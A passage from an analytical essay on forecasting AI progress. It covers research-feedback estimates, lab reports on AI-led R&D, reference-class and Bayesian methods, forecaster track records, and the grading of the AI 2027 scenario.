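To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a little under 0.6, so a one-point gain eventually leads to a further gain of about 0.6 points, then about 0.3, and so on. The feedback more than doubles the original gain before dying out. The economists conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be strengthening.

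This calculation is rough, and plausible changes to its inputs can reverse the answer. The paper cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, not 4.

| Assumptions | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Strength of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, staff 4 times as productive | 15% | 9% | 0.6 |
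| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, staff 4 times as productive | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, staff twice as productive | 15% | 4% | 0.3 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, staff twice as productive | 7% | 4% | 0.6 |

Only the second row exceeds 1, and it relies on a productivity figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. But averaging over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, productivity would have risen about 19% per point, above their threshold. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) write that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

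Even when feedback is strong, developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each cycle rapidly approaches zero. Suppose every cycle takes a year, and the first doubles AI's ability, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by eight. Growth is faster than exponential, but AI's ability is still finite in every future year. If training or experiments set a minimum length for the cycle, a hyperbolic curve would be the wrong one to extrapolate.

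### What the laboratories report

The most direct evidence on AI-driven research comes from the companies that develop AI, and outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

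The share of the work Claude does also differs from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the speed of research. Anthropic says it has found no sustained twofold acceleration. That fits METR's estimate that the company's capability index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, although the range around that estimate extends well above 2.

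Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of published results on CORE-Bench, a test that supplies each paper's code and data, to nearly all of them within 15 months. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI values the help, but computing is an input to research and doesn't directly measure how much more the researchers discovered.

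Some observers outside the companies are less enthusiastic. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Naam sees little sign of an explosion in OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks, where progress has been much slower than on benchmarks. His reading and Anthropic's are compatible if AI now does much of the routine work while people still do the parts that determine the pace.

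In a METR study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These forecasts are compatible because a machine could train its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

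### Has any other science sped up?

All these company figures concern AI research or software. To show that AI was speeding up another field, a forecaster would need a measure of that field's progress, such as the number of effective new drugs or the cost of a material, and evidence that it improved faster after researchers there adopted AI. A single discovery made with AI isn't enough, because it doesn't show that the field now makes discoveries faster than it did before.

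Mathematics and other fields where computers can check the answers are the most likely to change first. Cunningham and colleagues expect long-standing mathematical puzzles to be solved, and perhaps breakthroughs in computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. Rapid progress in mathematics would therefore be weak evidence that medicine was about to follow, because new treatments have to be tested on patients.

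The wider economy shows little sign of a general speed-up so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives can be wrong, and research could speed up well before firms benefit from it.

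The timing of any later effect is also unknown. A leading indicator needs a fairly stable lag, and forecasters can't measure the lag between AI research and another science until that science has changed pace. They can estimate it from the length of clinical trials, the time needed to build laboratories, or the history of earlier technologies, but these give different answers.

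## How can rival choices of domain be tested against each other?

To test a trend in computing prices against a trend in world output, forecasters have to use each to predict the same observable outcome for the same date, such as US output per hour in 2030, and then see which prediction came closer. They need a shared outcome because the two trends measure different quantities, and both may continue exactly as projected.

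Each trend needs a link, a rule that converts its metric into the shared outcome. The test covers the trend and the link together, so a bad result doesn't show which of them failed. Scoring the metric separately helps identify the source of the error. Kurzweil's early projections of computing prices held up, but his forecast of productivity growth was badly wrong, which suggests a faulty link. Starr projected electricity's share of energy use from its own past, which required no link, so his error must have come from the trend.

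### Reference class tennis

People often defend a link by pointing to past cases that turned out the same way. This runs into the reference class problem, because any new case belongs to many sets of past cases, and those sets have different records. In AI Impacts' study, 11 of the 16 trends in product features had a large discontinuity, but neither of the two AI trends had even a 10-year one. A forecaster who groups future AI progress with product features will therefore think a jump more likely than one who groups it with past AI trends.

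In "reference class tennis", each side picks the cases that favour it. Someone who expects gradual progress cites solar panels and semiconductors. An opponent answers with nuclear weapons, and the first person replies that a bomb needs a critical mass while AI doesn't. The exchange can go on indefinitely, because every technology resembles AI in some respects.

The National Research Council describes a procedure, developed by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, that makes it harder to pick favourable cases. An administrator describes the current situation and asks at least five experts to list as many similar past cases as they can. The experts rate how similar each case is and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the current situation. The administrator then applies a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the most similar case. The Council reports that such a structured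 search makes forecasts by analogy more accurate. The procedure helps less with an unprecedented change, because the experts may rate every past case a poor match.

### Hindcasts and probability scores

Researchers can test rival trends many times without a long wait by hindcasting, which means using earlier data to forecast outcomes that are already known. Farmer and Lafond made thousands of cost forecasts this way. But the trend that forecasts best can depend on the period tested. From 1973 to 1995, energy would have looked like a better guide to US productivity than computing, because energy use per person stopped growing rapidly and productivity growth slowed, while computing sped up. From 1995 to 2004, computing would have looked better, because productivity growth revived and growth in energy use per person did not.

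Hindcasters also know what happened, so anyone who now chooses domains for a test starting in 1967 knows that computing did well. Researchers who test AI systems as forecasters face a similar problem. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), most claims that these systems match the best human forecasters come from tests on questions that already had answers, and nobody has reliably reproduced the results on live questions. A fair hindcast would take its list of domains from documents of the time and estimate each link from data available then. Albright's study came close, because Kahn and Wiener had published their list 33 years before the deadline.

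Probability scores are more informative than counts of hits for comparing forecasters. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its own forecasts, but whether that is a good record depends on how likely each event seemed beforehand. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and one who gives 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

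The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
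|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 17 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this overstates the evidence because the three results weren't independent. The same advances in language models raised all three scores, so the combined ratio is probably closer to the 2 or 3 expected from a single result. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions that the researchers could score by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. A good record in one domain is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in another.

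### Experts against models in energy

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared two ways of forecasting the costs of six energy technologies. They took experts' past forecasts and generated rival ones from Moore's law and Wright's law, starting from various earlier years, then checked both against actual costs in 2019.

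The models' ranges were more likely than the experts' to include the actual cost, and their medians were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that widespread policies, along with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, despite their worse record. This fits the finding in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) that experts' forecasts are often seriously overconfident.

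Six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests if their costs are correlated. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports the team's caution that it studied one period and a set of correlated technologies. For example, a policy that made solar panels cheaper may also have helped wind turbines.

Experts may be more useful to forecasters when asked about a technology's characteristics than when asked for its growth rate. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much they had to be tailored to customers, then projected costs using measured rates from similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. A forecaster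 comparing domains could likewise ask experts how each domain is linked to transformative progress and use data for the growth rate.

### A starting probability from several classes

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses several reference classes to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* gives ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures as examples of such classes. Davidson's estimate is a prior, a probability to hold before looking at detailed evidence. It is "semi-informative" because it uses little more than when research began, how much effort has gone into it and the fact that it has not yet succeeded.

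As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. The reference classes suggest a chance of success on the first trial, and each failure lowers the estimate for the next one. In a simple version, if the first trial has a chance p and n trials have failed, the chance of success within the next m trials is

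m / (1/p − 1 + n + m).

Suppose a trial is one year, AI research began in 1956 and the forecaster is writing in 2020. Then n is 64, and m is 16 for a forecast to 2036. If p is 1 in 300, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

A forecaster can also measure trials by research effort or computation instead of years. If researchers put as much effort into AI between 2020 and 2036 as in the previous 64 years, m rises from 16 to 64. The table uses the formula to illustrate how much this matters.

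| Chance on the first trial | By 2036, counting years | By 2036, counting research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 28% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 6% |

Defining a trial therefore also involves choosing a domain, since a forecaster who counts computation is extrapolating computation. When Davidson varied the definition and the other inputs, his plausible estimates ranged from 1% to 18% by 2036, with a central estimate of about 8%.

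One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that no clear event counts as the first trial and called the prior useless. Another, on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other ambitious goals, such as mind reading or accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. A forecaster could therefore test the prior by listing the technologies that researchers were seeking in the 1950s, applying it to each and counting how many arrived. AGI alone can't test an 8% forecast, because either outcome in 2036 would be compatible with many different probabilities.

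### What forecasting panels missed

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

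The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader noted that the set had only 15, so 33% meant solving five and 14% would have meant about two. The set also changes over time, and later scores may be lower.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon soon looked cautious too. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon any model had reached at 80% success was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's original long-run rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, which was already close to the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

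The same experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, if it arrives before 2100. Their low forecast for the programming test is only weak evidence that this date is too late, because someone can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about how little those scores mean for real work. The experts were also predicting when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, because of an error involving another question that had experts predict panelists' later judgement.

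In a separate survey, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results, some of which follow.

| Outcome | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
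| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents did fairly well on benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half tended to forecast faster benchmark progress but scored about the same as those who expected later dates, so one year of results gave no good reason to prefer either group. Some of the disagreement is over how much one can infer from benchmark scores about progress towards machines that can replace people. Epoch AI notes that this is largely where Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a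 wait of several decades, differ.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But people who always predict fast progress will score well after any 18 months of fast progress, so the ranking may not last.

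### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, gave dated predictions for many measures. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converted them to a common unit, the pace of progress as a percentage of the pace predicted. It put the overall pace in 2025 at about 65%.

The results differed considerably by measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the project's original model, but at 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error.

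The overall grade also depends on the method of averaging. The AI Futures Project grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of them concern computing, which the project considers less informative than direct measures of ability. Deciding how much computing should count towards the grade is another version of the problem of choosing a domain. In the scenario, AI automates coding by about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. This would take 32 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, until late 2027, or 25 months at 84%, until spring 2027.

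*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later raised the pace to 70–90%. By then the project had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades aren't fully comparable. The scenario does much worse on real research tasks, where Naam finds that it greatly overestimates the length of task that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google. The method also assumes that later events will follow the scenario's order and that only their timing will differ. A grade based on revenue and test scores doesn't show whether automated coding would lead to superintelligence.

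### An invented Bayesian example

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much one result should change their trust in rival trends. Suppose they start out trusting two trends from different domains equally, and each trend predicts next year's change in the natural logarithm of the same outcome. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. Trend A predicts a change of 0.7, which means the outcome roughly doubles. Trend B predicts 0.2, a rise of about 22%. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.2.
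2. The observed change is 0.5, a rise of about 65%. A missed by 1 standard deviation and B by 1.5.
3. With normally distributed errors, the likelihood of a miss of z standard deviations is proportional to e^(−z²/2). This gives 0.61 for A and 0.32 for B, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.
4. A's weight rises from 0.5 to 1.9/(1 + 1.9), or about 0.65.

A year's evidence therefore changes the forecaster's view only modestly. The size of the change depends on how precise the forecasts are once any uncertainty in the links is included.

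| Standard deviation of each forecast | Likelihood ratio | New weight on trend A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.54 |

Bayes' rule can also make a forecaster confident in a wrong trend. If the outcome rose by 0.5 every year for five years, and the forecaster treated the years as independent, A's weight would reach about 0.96 even though A overestimated growth every year. The calculation compares only the listed trends, so the one that fits better gains weight even if neither is right.

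### A target that has never occurred

The update in the example is about how fast an observable outcome grows. It doesn't test whether transformative change happens at any particular level of that outcome. Two forecasters who agree on the growth curve but place the threshold for transformative change a thousandfold apart will make the same predictions until the lower threshold is reached, so data from before then can't distinguish between their views.

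The target's continued absence is evidence against reference classes that gave it a higher chance, but this evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had given equal weight to two reference classes in Davidson's model, one with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 and the other with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The probability of 64 years without success is about 61% under the first and 94% under the second, so those years would lower the first class's weight only from 0.5 to 0.39.

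Forecasters learn more from intermediate outcomes on which the rivals disagree. Christiano's test, whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, is good in principle. But he and Yudkowsky both expect fairly ordinary growth until AI is much more capable, so they could wait years without learning who is right. Forecasters would get an earlier result by tracking changes in the length of real tasks that AI completes at work. This would test how benchmark results relate to useful work, but not whether useful work leads to a transformed world.

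### When to average

Averaging works best when the trends' errors tend to cancel. In the invented example, the average forecast of 0.45 missed the observed value by 0.05, while A and B missed by 0.2 and 0.3. If two unbiased forecasts have independent errors, their simple average has a smaller expected squared error than the better forecast alone as long as the worse forecast's error variance is less than three times the better one's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. Averaging two forecasts that depend on the same estimate of computing growth may therefore improve accuracy only slightly.

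Averaging forecasts can't remove a bias they share. Both methods in Meng's study underestimated progress in almost every technology, so their average would usually have underestimated it too. A forecaster also shouldn't average in a trend with no plausible connection to the outcome, such as the number of stored photographs, just to include another domain.

Choosing one domain makes sense when it has clearly predicted the shared outcome better than the others, or when the others have no credible link to that outcome. More often, the evidence doesn't show which of several reasonable models is best. *The structure of technological learning* found that, even with the same learning rate, defensible assumptions about how manufacturers learn led to materially different cost forecasts for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen.

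When the forecast is a date, averaging the probabilities is usually better than averaging the dates. If one trend points to 2030 and another to 2100, the average date is 2065, which neither trend supports. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities and gives each a weight. The AI Futures Project combines its three forecasts of an automated coder in this way. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters favour coding uplift partly because they are more certain how much uplift corresponds to an automated coder, so the weights depend on how well each measure can be linked to the forecast event as well as on the trends.

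A mixture should also leave some probability for errors that all its models share. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, used the combined model to estimate a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, then lowered this to 60% to allow for what the model left out. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the project's earlier model, moving its median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate.
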